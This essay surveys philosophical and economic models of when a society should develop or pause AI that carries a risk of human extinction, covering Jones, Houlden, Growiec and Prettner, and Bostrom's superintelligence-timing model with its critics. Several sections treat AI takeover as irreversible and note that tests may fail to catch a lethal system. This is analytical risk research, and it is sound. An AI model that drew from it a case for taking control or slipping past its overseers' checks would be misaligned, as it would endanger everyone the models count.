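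Under this reply, if the value disappears as soon as total welfare becomes negative, one person's slightly worse life could destroy nearly everything of value in the future. A defender could say instead that the value fades gradually as lives get worse, but would then have to explain how fast.

Mogensen's discussion of Cohen suggests a reason for some such condition. Cohen wants to conserve things that are valuable on the whole, not unjust institutions that merely have some good features. Mogensen thinks that if humanity's future would contain so much suffering that a utilitarian would prefer extinction, this is strong evidence that humanity is not valuable on the whole. That makes the condition less arbitrary, but it also gives welfare a large role in deciding when survival matters.

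Counting only welfare also has difficulties. In the abstract that Queen's University reproduces, Clifton objects that a dystopia may contain more total happiness than a utopia. For example, a dystopia of a trillion people with barely good lives could have a higher total than a utopia of a billion people with excellent lives. Someone who thinks losing the utopia would be much worse must count something besides total happiness, and then faces Fanciullo's question about how much weight to give it.

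### Who may impose the gamble

The scores in the weighted example would be the same whether everyone on Earth had agreed to the gamble or one company had taken it for them. Many people would think it matters who made the choice.

Pettigrew gives the example of eight climbers roped together. Their leader must decide whether to cross a dangerous stretch where a fall would badly injure them all. She has no time to consult them, but she knows that they all value the summit equally and fear injury equally, and that five would take the risk and three would not. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back. He argues that when a decision could harm others, we should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. He doesn't give the most cautious person a veto, and he accepts that a government may build nuclear power stations even if some reasonable people think the dangers outweigh the benefits. But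 since most people seem to be cautious, he suggests that even a donor who enjoys risk may have to support the Quiet End Foundation.

Mogensen answers that we cannot evaluate a gamble from the perspective of someone who would exist in only some of its outcomes, because that person has no level of welfare in the others. He also thinks a rule about other people's attitudes to risk expresses respect for them as persons rather than identifying the best outcome. A theory based on such respect might therefore be a better guide to who may impose the gamble.

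One such theory is the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if it would break any set of rules for behaviour that nobody could reasonably reject. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) explain in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* that Scanlon limits the reasons people can give for rejecting a rule. The reasons must be individuals' own, so small complaints from many people do not add up to a large one. People also cannot appeal to impersonal values, such as the beauty of a landscape that nobody will see.

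In *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), Finneron-Burns applies contractualism to extinction. She considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and cause psychological trauma. She argues that a contractualist can accept only the last two.

If she is right, neither weight in the example gives anyone a complaint, because unfinished science and the end of a valuable species are impersonal losses. A scientist could still object that losing her life's work would greatly distress her, but she would be objecting on her own behalf, not on behalf of science. It also seems to follow that extinction would wrong nobody if everyone freely chose to have no children and nobody suffered as a result. Kaczmarek and Beard disagree, arguing that even a unanimous decision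 to go extinct would wrong the dead who made sacrifices for posterity.

Finneron-Burns argues that people who are never born have no complaint, because we can wrong only people who exist at some time. If we don't create someone, nobody exists to bear a burden. Beard and Kaczmarek question this argument too, replying that people have an interest in benefits as well as in avoiding burdens. Following Parfit, they say that existence can be good for a person without being better for them than never existing. On this view, by not creating a happy person, we fail to do something that would have been good for them, and we may owe them a justification.

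This could lead to an absurd result. Almost everything we do affects who is born, so if everyone we failed to create had a strong complaint, almost every rule could be rejected. Beard and Kaczmarek answer that these complaints need not be as strong as those of existing people. But if the complaints are weak, and contractualists do not add them up, trillions of possible people may have little influence on the decision.

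For people now alive, contractualism does not always forbid the gamble. Suppose the technology has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. If it succeeds, a dying patient will live 40 more years instead of one, and a healthy person 65 instead of 60. In expectation, the patient gains 35 years from developing it, and the healthy person loses a year and a half. If we compare their prospects, the patient has a much stronger complaint against stopping than the healthy person has against the gamble. But the healthy person's complaint is stronger if we compare what finally happens to them, because the technology could take 60 years from the healthy person, while giving it up would deprive the patient of only 39. So the verdict depends on whether people may complain about the risk itself or only about the harm that results.

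Consent could remove some of these complaints. The patient may be willing to risk her own life, but the technology could also kill people who had refused. If everyone had to agree, each of about eight billion people would have a veto, and young children could not consent. But the patient has not consented to stopping the technology either, so a rule requiring everyone's consent would forbid both options, unless imposing a risk of death needs consent and withholding a possible cure does not.

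## How long a society should run a technology that could destroy it: Jones's growth model

Economists often set aside disagreements like the one between the patient and the healthy person by imagining a social planner, a single decision-maker who adds up everyone's welfare and picks the option with the largest total. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones gives this planner an AI that makes the economy grow much faster but might kill everyone in any year it runs. The planner can turn it off and keep what it has produced, so the question is how many years to run it.

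### Setting the number of years

Let g be the yearly growth of consumption per person while the AI runs, δ the yearly risk of extinction, and T the number of years. If consumption starts at 1, it ends at e^(gT), and the chance that humanity survives is e^(−δT). The working paper, Jones (2023), *The A.I. Dilemma*, simplifies further by making all the growth and all the danger arrive at once. Survivors then consume the higher amount forever. The planner chooses T to maximise:

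> e^(−δT) × u(c), where c = e^(gT)

Here u(c) is a person's utility from a year of life at consumption c, and being dead has a utility of zero. Population size and the discount rate would only multiply the whole expression, so they cannot change the best T, just as the size of the future alone did not change the break-even risk.

The planner also has to know how much people would lose by dying. Jones infers this from standard American estimates, which value the life of a 40-year-old with about 40 years left at around $10 million. That is $250,000 per year of life, or roughly six times the average person's yearly consumption of $40,000. In the model, v stands for this ratio today.

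In the simplest case, utility rises with the logarithm of consumption, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount. The planner then maximises:

> e^(−δT) × (v + gT)

Running the AI a little longer adds utility at rate g, but it also exposes everything people have by then, v + gT, to a risk of δ. The planner should continue until these are equal:

> g = δ × (v + gT), so T = 1/δ − v/g

With 10 per cent growth, a 1 per cent yearly risk and v = 6, T is 100 − 60, or 40 years. Consumption rises 55-fold over that time, compared with an 18-fold rise in American income per person since 1870. The chance of survival is e^(−0.4), or about 67 per cent, so the planner accepts about a one-in-three chance of ending humanity.

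Jones calls the risk figures "completely made up", and a small change in them reverses the result. At a risk of 2 per cent a year, the formula gives −10 years, which means the planner should never turn the AI on. The result reverses at a risk of g/v, or about 1.7 per cent a year.

Even at an annual extinction risk of 1 per cent, the case for running the AI for the full 40 years is weak. Expected utility is 6 without the AI, 6.55 if it runs for 20 years and 6.70 if it runs for 40. The second 20 years therefore add only 0.15, while raising the total extinction risk from 18 to 33 per cent.

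### Why richer people should gamble less

Logarithmic utility has no upper limit, but economists often use functions that flatten faster as consumption rises. The parameter γ measures how fast utility flattens, with γ = 1 giving logarithmic utility. At γ = 2, each doubling of consumption adds half as much utility as the one before, so the total gain from getting richer is limited.

With Jones's value of life, an average American now has a yearly utility of 6. Unlimited consumption could raise that to at most 7 at γ = 2, or 6.5 at γ = 3, so people have much more to lose than to gain. With 10 per cent growth and a 1 per cent yearly risk, the planner should run the AI for 4.5 years at γ = 2, accepting a 4 per cent chance of extinction, and for 2.4 years at γ = 3, accepting 2 per cent. In a LessWrong post, *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, harsimony (2024) puts people's measured γ at around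 1.5. At that value, the same method gives about eight years and an 8 per cent risk.

The case for caution is weaker for the poor, because extra consumption is worth more to them. Under logarithmic utility, someone who consumes a tenth as much as the average American has a v of about 3.7. At a 2 per cent yearly risk, the average American should reject the AI, but the poorer person should want it to run for 13 years. A planner who uses the American figure for everyone ignores this disagreement.

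New products might also raise the upper limit itself, a point Tom Houlden (2024) credits to the economist Philip Trammell in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*. A thousand years ago, a person with unlimited wealth could not buy modern medicines. If AI would invent things that no amount of money can buy today, a fixed limit of 7 understates what people could gain, and γ = 2 no longer justifies so much caution.

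### What longer lives change

In the second model in Jones's working paper, the planner either adopts the AI permanently or never does, and the risk of extinction arises only once, at adoption. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, consumption grows by 10 per cent a year or immediately becomes unlimited, and the death rate may halve. The table shows the highest extinction risk the planner should accept.

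| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

At γ = 2 or 3, unlimited wealth justifies hardly more risk than 10 per cent growth does, but longer lives raise the acceptable risk greatly. Jones explains that a lower death rate and a lower extinction risk are "in the same units", since each gives people more years to live. Extra years do not lose their value as extra consumption does.

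Most of the 29 per cent comes from halving the death rate. The planner discounts the future at 1 per cent a year, and a 1 per cent death rate has the same effect, which raises the total discount rate to 2 per cent. Halving the death rate lowers the total to 1.5 per cent. The value of a constant stream of utility is proportional to one divided by this rate, so the break-even risk is 1 − 1.5/2, or 25 per cent, even without any gain in consumption.

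In the working paper, at γ = 2 and with unlimited consumption, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if death rates stay the same, but raises it from 30 to 91 per cent if they halve. The second result depends heavily on population growth. The working paper holds the birth rate constant, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever, and most of the added value comes from additional people. Jones checks this with a simpler case in which the same number of people are born each year. Doubling their lifespans then justifies a risk of up to 50 per cent if the planner does not discount the future.

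Houlden describes a version of the model with two discount rates, one that people apply to their own future years and one that the planner applies to later generations. If people discount their own futures by 1 per cent a year, doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of about 25 per cent. The weight on later generations hardly affects this figure, because every generation's lives lengthen in the same proportion. Jones's slides for an October 2025 talk, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, also give 25 per cent, even if the planner does not discount later generations. But when AI brings only unlimited consumption, caring more about those generations makes the planner more cautious, since ordinary growth would have made them rich anyway.

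### Counting additional people

AI might also increase the number of people, for example by making it possible to settle other planets or create digital minds. In the model where the planner chooses T, Houlden shows that population growth while the AI runs offsets the extinction risk. With logarithmic utility, a 1 per cent yearly risk and 0.5 per cent population growth, the planner acts as if the risk were 0.5 per cent. The planner then runs the AI for 140 years instead of 40, with a 75 per cent chance of extinction. If the population grew by 1 per cent a year or more, the planner would never have a reason to stop.

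Someone who accepts the intuition of neutrality would not let additional people offset the risk in this way. An intermediate view counts additional people but gives each less weight as the population grows. harsimony calculates the acceptable risk under several weightings, assuming that AI raises population growth from 1 to 2 per cent a year. The acceptable risk is 52 per cent if every person counts equally, 36 per cent if value rises with the logarithm of population, and 8 per cent if value levels off even faster.

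However, the logarithmic figure is unreliable. The post sets today's population to 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero, so a future in which the population never grew would be worth no more than extinction. Because extinction has a fixed value of zero, adding or subtracting a constant changes the result, though the post treats this as a harmless change of scale.

### Ordinary growth and pauses

The formula for T assumes that the economy stops growing when the AI is off. Houlden lets it grow by 2 per cent a year without AI, with growth and risk arriving over time. With nearly logarithmic utility, 10 per cent AI growth and a 1 per cent yearly risk, the planner should run the AI for 15 years, down from 37. Growth without AI makes turning the AI off more attractive because people still get richer, only more slowly. The effect is smaller if AI growth is 30 per cent a year, since 2 per cent is then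 a poor substitute.

Houlden next considers pausing before the AI starts. Bostrom's 2026 model, which counts only people now alive, also concentrates on when to start. Suppose AI brings annual growth of 30 per cent, and a six-month pause lowers the yearly extinction risk from 1 per cent to 0.95 or 0.9 per cent. The pause improves welfare only if utility flattens slowly as consumption rises and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger reduction. In the best case, the pause raises the value of the future by 3.27 per cent. Where it lowers welfare, the loss is around 0.4 per cent.

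The post then lets the planner choose the length of the pause, with the yearly risk falling by 10 or 20 per cent for each year of waiting. It originally concluded that in many cases it was best not to pause. In August 2025 Houlden added a correction explaining that the code had found local optima, which are better than nearby choices but not necessarily the best overall. The new code found that some pauses were worthwhile. The post still shows the original table, whose zero-length pauses are not good evidence against pausing.

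All these pauses also depend on the assumption that waiting makes AI safer. Houlden acknowledges that making AI safer would probably require investment in safety research as well as time.

### A planner who accepts almost no risk

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a much more cautious conclusion with a similar model. Their planner compares a world that grows by 1.75 per cent a year with one in which AI takes control of the main decisions and growth accelerates. If AI growth is 30 per cent and the discount rate is 3 per cent, the planner accepts an immediate extinction risk of 45 per cent with logarithmic utility, 0.28 per cent at γ = 1.5, and about 0.001 per cent at γ = 2. (One sentence in the paper gives the middle figure as 0.0028 per cent, but 0.0028 is the probability, not the percentage.)

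The planner tolerates extinction more readily if it comes later. With the same growth and discount rates, a planner with logarithmic utility accepts certain extinction if it comes at least 42 years after the takeover, while one with γ = 2 accepts it only if it comes at least 379 years after. But if the danger keeps rising as people consume more, the planner with γ = 2 should never develop the AI.

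These figures are so low at γ = 2 mainly because the model places such a high value on life. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a minimum level of consumption, which they call subsistence. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that level. For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, subsistence would be less than a dollar a year. At γ = 2, a year of life would be worth about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. Using six instead, with the same growth and discount rates, raises the acceptable risk from 0.001 per cent to about 8 per cent. The flattening of utility is a good reason for caution, but it does not by itself justify refusing a one-in-a-thousand risk.

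With logarithmic utility, Growiec and Prettner find that the planner would give up 87.5 per cent of consumption in every future year to remove a 10 per cent risk of immediate extinction. This is less severe than it sounds, because at 30 per cent growth the loss delays each level of consumption by only about seven years.

### Paying to make the technology safer

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that people will develop AI and asks how much they should spend on making it less dangerous. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of US GDP per person. The calculation counts only people now alive. For comparison, Jones notes that Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP in response to Covid-19, which killed about 0.3 per cent of the population.

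The right amount to spend also depends on how much risk the money can remove. In the main example, AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone after ten years, and no amount of spending can remove more than half of that risk. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The planner should then spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent. If the planner also counts a future population the same size as the present one, the right amount rises to 29.5 per cent of GDP a year.

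Nobody knows how well such spending would work, so Jones repeats the calculation ten million times with different assumptions. The average result is 8.1 per cent of GDP, but in a third of the runs the planner should spend nothing, because the risk is too small or the spending too ineffective. The model is therefore a better argument for researching whether safety spending works than for any particular budget.

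### Adding survival and progress

None of these planners values survival or progress beyond their effects on people's welfare. To include both in the logarithmic model, let a be the value of humanity's existence in a given year, and let k be the value of the discoveries that each year of running the AI adds. Both use the same scale as utility. The planner then maximises:

> e^(−δT) × (v + a + (g + k)T)
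>
> T = 1/δ − (v + a)/(g + k)

Valuing survival shortens the time a society should run the technology, just as a higher value of life would. If a is 2, which equals a third of people's present utility, T falls from 40 years to 20 and the accepted risk falls from 33 to 18 per cent. If a is 4, the planner should never start. Valuing progress has the opposite effect. If k is 0.05, T rises to 60 years and the accepted risk to 45 per cent.

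Progress makes a larger proportional difference to T when utility from consumption flattens quickly. At γ = 2, the same k raises T from 4.5 years to about 14, and the risk from 4 to 13 per cent. This is because extra consumption soon adds little utility, while in this example each year of discoveries is worth as much as the last. If further discoveries also become less valuable, the planner should stop sooner.

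The formula also assumes that discoveries lose all their value if humanity dies out. Under that assumption, even a planner who cares only about discoveries would stop after 1/δ, or 100 years, to protect what people had already learned. But on the view that ranks worlds by the greatest excellence anyone attains, extinction does not cancel past achievements. If discoveries come year by year and keep their value even after extinction, the same planner would never stop, because each further year could add to their total value without putting the value of earlier discoveries at risk.

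Valuing survival would also weaken the argument from longer lives. Jones acknowledges that in his models a 10 per cent chance of extinction is as bad as the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, and that many people would find extinction worse. Parfit draws the same distinction when he compares the two wars. Longer lives alone would justify a 25 per cent risk of extinction, but this falls to about 14 per cent if humanity's existence is itself worth as much as all the welfare people would have without AI.

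In the spending model, people will develop the AI whatever the planner decides. Extinction would end both humanity and its future discoveries, so valuing either survival or progress is a reason to spend more on safety.

### One planner, one decision and a safe way to stop

harsimony calls the assumption that society can make a collective decision about AI "a big if". In practice, a few companies may decide, and Growiec and Prettner suggest that their leaders are probably less averse to risk than most people and may feel forced to gamble by competition. Jones adds that the companies' choices impose risks on everyone else, and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research. A T of 40 years therefore describes what a planner should do, and gives no reason to expect that competing companies would stop then.

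The planner also makes only one decision, with full knowledge of the risk. If the risk stayed the same, reconsidering later would not change a 40-year plan, because after ten years v has risen to 7 and the formula gives 30 more years. Learning more about the risk would change the plan. Suppose the yearly risk is equally likely to be 1 or 2 per cent. If the planner must choose T without knowing which, the best expected utility is about 6.04, barely above the 6 from never starting. If the planner can find out first, it is 6.35. Houlden similarly argues that a pause may be valuable because it gives people time to learn whether AI is safe.

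The second model's cutoffs are also for a single gamble. A society that accepted a 29 per cent risk at each of four turning points would have about a one-in-four chance of surviving them all.

Finally, the formula for T assumes that society can stop safely, so that after T years the danger disappears and people keep everything they have gained. A constant risk from other sources, such as asteroids, would not change the answer, because it reduces the value of the future by the same proportion whatever T is. But if stagnation has growing dangers of its own, as Aschenbrenner argues, running the AI might reduce the total risk.

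People might also be unable to turn the AI off. Growiec and Prettner expect an AI takeover to be irreversible, in which case the planner must either never start the AI or run it forever. In Jones's simple model, even a 1 per cent yearly risk eventually makes extinction certain if the AI never stops, so a planner who would otherwise have run it for 40 years should not start it.

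## When to build superintelligence if only people now alive count: Bostrom's 2026 model

Even if people cannot turn off a dangerous technology once it is running, they can choose whether and when to launch it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) studies this choice for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He counts only people now alive and finds that they often do best with a delay of a few years or none at all. In *Astronomical Waste*, he had counted everyone who might ever live and concluded that a delay of millions of years could be worthwhile.

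Bostrom is partly answering Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban on building superintelligence. He points out that everyone will also die if nobody builds it, and that about 170,000 people die every day. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Surgery might kill the patient at once, but the disease will kill them without it, and waiting for a better surgeon is also dangerous. He thinks this comparison is better than Russian roulette, where anyone who refuses to play is safe.

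Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, leaves future generations for later work, and sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds. He writes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In the discussion below the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, which makes its implications worth knowing.

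### Where the 97 per cent comes from

In the simplest model, people launch superintelligence now or never. World life expectancy at birth is about 73 years and the median age is a little over 30, so Bostrom gives the average living person 40 more years. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine would keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. In rich countries that is about 0.07 per cent a year. Someone who faced the same risk every year would live for 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400. If x is the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when:

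> (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds when x is below about 97 per cent. The break-even formula is the same as before, with value measured in years of life.

A much smaller benefit would still justify a large risk. If success extended the average person's remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the break-even risk would be 33 per cent. If it also made each year twice as good, the figure would be 67 per cent.

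However, a launch can raise average life expectancy even if most people gain nothing from it. Suppose only a tenth of people received the treatment that let them live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, so launching would raise the average at any risk below 77 per cent. But the other nine-tenths would bear that risk without living any longer if the launch succeeded.

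### Waiting for safer AI

Bostrom then lets safety work reduce the risk by a fixed percentage each year. Waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die while they wait. People should launch once the risk has fallen to:

> (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, 1/40, and m₁ is the rate afterwards, 1/1,400. The risk falls at rate r, which is about 0.105 if safety work removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year. People should then launch when the risk reaches about 19 per cent. At that point, another year of work would lower the risk by about two percentage points, but ordinary deaths during the year would reduce people's chance of reaching the long life by about as much. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, the wait is 9.4 years.

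Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an earlier launch. Starting from the same 50 per cent, people should wait only 3.9 years if the risk halves every year, because the work is soon done. If the risk falls by 1 per cent a year, they should launch at once, because too many of them would die before waiting made much difference. Slow progress justifies a long wait only when the initial risk is very high. At 95 per cent, with the risk falling by 1 per cent a year, the formula gives about 31 years. (The published table gives 14.3, the same as for a risk of 80 per cent, which looks like a mistake.)

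Much of this impatience comes from counting only living people. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, also weighs the danger of launching against that of waiting. For someone who cares about humanity's survival, the danger of waiting is extinction from other causes, not the ordinary deaths of individuals. If that danger is 0.1 per cent a year, and the launch risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait rises from 9.4 years to about 38, and the risk at launch drops from about 19 per cent to just under 1 per cent. This difference illustrates Binder's worry that selfish actors who value their own survival will accept riskier gambles than humanity should.

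### Discounting, better lives and diminishing returns

Each row of the next table adds an assumption to the row above it. In every row, safety work removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year. The middle columns give the best delay for four levels of initial risk. The last column, calculated from Bostrom's formulas, gives the break-even risk, at which launching now is as good as never launching.

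| Assumptions | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk | Now or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 97% |
| Future discounted at 3% a year | none | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years | 44% |
| Life after launch twice as good | none | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years | 72% |
| Extra years worth less and less | none | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years | 61% |

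Discounting has by far the largest effect on the choice between now and never. At 3 per cent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years today, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The long life is then less than twice as valuable as the short one, instead of 35 times as valuable. The 97 per cent figure therefore depends on people caring as much about a year in the distant future as about next year.

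With discounting, some of the optimal delays are too long to take literally. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by only 0.1 per cent a year, the optimal delay in the model is 142 years. About 3 per cent of people now alive would survive that long in the model, but only because everyone in it has the same yearly chance of dying at any age. In reality they would all be dead, so for them the delay amounts to never launching.

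A better life after the launch makes people more impatient, but only up to a point. Even if that life were infinitely good, people in the table's third row should still wait whenever the risk was above about 34 per cent. This is because the better that life would be, the more people lose by dying in a failed launch as well as by dying before the launch.

The last row takes into account that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once. Based on studies in health economics, Bostrom assumes that the value of a life rises with its length to the power of 0.74, so a life twice as long is about 1.7 times as good. This adds some caution, but someone who starts with a 50 per cent risk still launches when it has fallen to 21 per cent. An exponent that fits choices about ordinary lifespans may not fit the value of a 900th year. If extra centuries add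 almost nothing, people should accept much less risk, as Jones found for extra consumption.

### Priority to the worse off

Many moral theories give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose if superintelligence kills everyone and more to gain if it succeeds. The old and sick may also die before a later, safer launch. He does not quantify this effect.

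Its direction depends partly on whether old people count as better off because they have already had more life. Bostrom argues against counting them that way with the case of a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 from a genetic disease, when a single dose of medicine could let one of them live to 50. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to the medicine merely because he has lived for less time.

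A view that Bostrom calls the "full cup" favours a much later launch. It holds that dying before about 70 is bad, but that living much longer adds little. Success is then less valuable, and young people have the most to lose from failure. Bostrom replies that extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because of illness, loneliness and lost abilities, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would trade at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value the time they have left, but it hardly shows that they would value another thousand years in proportion.

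The priority argument also depends on sick and poor people getting the new treatments. If the treatments went mainly to the rich, the poor would face the same risk of extinction for a smaller benefit.

### Hurrying and then pausing

These models assume people could launch the technology today. A more realistic version has two periods: first the time until developers can build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, then any pause before they deploy it widely. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after AGI exists, because researchers can then test the actual system and use it to help.

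In Bostrom's illustrative schedule, the risk falls by 70 per cent a year for the first 3.6 months after AGI exists, and by 25 per cent over the next year. It then falls by 5 or 10 per cent a year for five years, and by 2 per cent a year after that. A pause of 1.3 years therefore removes nearly half the risk, and each further year removes much less.

The best pause often ends exactly when one of the fast periods does. Suppose AGI is ten years away and the risk falls by 5 per cent a year until then. The best pause after AGI arrives is 3.6 months if a launch today would carry a 20 per cent risk, and 1.3 years if it would carry a 50 per cent risk.

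If people could also speed up development, then in the 50 per cent case they should build AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch, a strategy Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The risk at launch would be about 26 per cent, compared with 16 per cent if they took the full ten years before the same pause. But they would avoid a decade in which about 22 per cent of them would have died.

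This advice depends on a burst of safety progress that nobody has observed. If the most useful safety research takes many years and must start before AGI exists, hurrying would lose more than Bostrom's schedule suggests. The advice also requires people to stop at the right moment, which Jack Clark of Anthropic imagines critics comparing to catching a falling knife (*Import AI 445*). Tests during the pause would help, but in Bostrom's model a system with a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone has an 80 per cent chance of passing each test.

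Competition makes the pause even harder. Bostrom thinks a pause is least dangerous when the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, because the pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he says any lead is now only a few months, much shorter than 1.3 years. A longer pause would need competitors to cooperate or governments to impose it. He warns that a government pause could push the work into secret or military programmes, and that an international one could become a permanent ban.

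### What people alive today want

In the LessWrong discussion, Jan Kulveit objects that people want more than long, healthy lives. They also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and they want to understand the world they live in. Bostrom replies that concern for children favours a later launch, while concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one. He thinks AI could help people understand the world, and he leaves their concern about the world ending to a future analysis of existential risk.

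Living people want humanity to survive, so a model of their interests should include that wish. Suppose someone cares about humanity's survival as much as she cares about the rest of her own life without superintelligence. In the first model, this lowers her break-even risk only from 97 to 94 per cent, because 1,400 years of life outweigh nearly everything else. With 3 per cent discounting, it lowers the figure from 44 to 28 per cent.

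The mathematician Olle Häggström doubts that most people would accept anything like these risks (Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*). He expects that if they were asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, they would find the question absurd, and would not answer 95 per cent or even 1 per cent. He argues that nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. Bostrom replied to a similar complaint from Kulveit that a patient makes the final decision about surgery, but someone can still analyse the options to inform that decision. This is a fair defence of doing the analysis, but the analogy is limited because an operation risks only the life of the patient who chooses it.

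### Leaving out future people

Another LessWrong commenter thinks that a view on which extinction matters only to those it kills should have no role in public decisions. The commenter argues that earlier generations who followed it would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity might have died out long ago. Bostrom replies that governments act more as if their goal were to benefit their present citizens than to benefit all possible future people equally. He adds that philosophers often work out what follows from a theory without accepting it.

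The commenter replies that people can care less about future generations without being indifferent to extinction, and that people plan centuries ahead in nuclear waste policy, for example. This seems right, and even a modest concern for the future makes the best wait much longer. Suppose people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations, as someone else in the discussion proposes. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, then by Bostrom's formula for life expectancy they could wait nearly 20 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch would be about 6 per cent instead of 19.

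Häggström cares about future generations too, and he thinks Bostrom's caveats make it too easy to avoid responsibility. If critics attack the reckless conclusion, Bostrom can say that he was exploring only one moral view. Some of the paper's wording supports this complaint. Its conclusion calls surgery the appropriate analogy without adding that this holds only on a person-affecting view. The PDF says it "becomes clear" that individual life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, while the LessWrong version says only that this "becomes plausible".

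Häggström is less fair when he points out that the paper sometimes recommends an immediate launch at a 95 per cent risk. In the basic timing model, this happens only if waiting for more safety work would not reduce the risk at all.

### If most people die and a few gain

Bostrom notes in a footnote that the probability of catastrophe can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A LessWrong commenter applies this to a case in which superintelligence kills 97 per cent of people and lets the rest live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42, so this would be an improvement under the first model. Most people would find this outcome monstrous, but anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's future should prefer it to a 97 per cent chance of extinction, because the survivors could rebuild, as in Parfit's lesser war.

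Bostrom replies that the first model shows only when life expectancy rises, not that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable. His later models include other considerations, such as the diminishing value of extra years. He also suggests that killing people at random may differ morally from allowing technological progress to continue, and that such killing would leave some people with far longer lives than others.

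The cases do differ in inequality, since extinction would kill everyone alike. But the distinction between killing and allowing fits a bystander better than a company that launches a system it knows may kill everyone. The commenter also notes that the problem remains at lower risks. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year, the basic timing model recommends launching when it reaches 32 per cent. In that model, launching then has the same value as killing 32 per cent of people for certain to give the others very long lives.

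### Long lives without the value of progress

Bostrom reaches these figures without giving any value to scientific discovery, great art or the settlement of other planets. Longer and better lives for people who already exist are enough to produce them. Someone who thinks progress has no value of its own may therefore still accept his argument and favour a very risky technology.

But the argument does not favour progress in general, because better medicine can weaken the case for building superintelligence soon. If ordinary medicine could let people live for 1,400 years, the first model would justify no extra risk from superintelligence unless superintelligence also made life better. Even the prospect of such medicine could justify a long delay. Bostrom says that if people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90 per cent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50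 years for safer AI, since most of them could expect to live that long.

The chance of finding such treatments without superintelligence may matter more than most of the numbers in Bostrom's tables. He thinks a breakthrough is more plausible if AGI is still several decades away but does not estimate its probability. At least one LessWrong commenter considers this a serious omission. The omission matters because the comparison with surgery works only if the patient has no safer treatment.

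Many people who want to slow AI down do not want to give it up. The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* and the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, both ask for slower development, not permanent stagnation. Bostrom would also slow development, but he would prefer to wait until AGI exists.

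## Halting technology at a dangerous level: whether stagnation is safe

In Bostrom's basic timing model, delay is harmful because people die of old age and disease while they wait. Delay could also endanger humanity as a whole. A society that gave up new technology today would still have its nuclear weapons, and its biologists would still know how to alter viruses. It would avoid the next dangerous invention but remain at risk from the current ones for as long as it existed.

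### Why a constant risk eventually ends in catastrophe

The hazard rate is the probability per year of an existential catastrophe. If it stays constant at δ, humanity's chance of surviving for T years is e^(−δT), as in Jones's model. With a hazard rate of 0.1 per cent, that chance is 90 per cent for a century, 37 per cent for a thousand years and about 1 in 22,000 for ten thousand years. A lower constant rate slows this decline, but at any constant rate above zero the chance of survival keeps shrinking towards zero, so a catastrophe is certain eventually. On average it comes after 1/δ years, which is a thousand years in this example.

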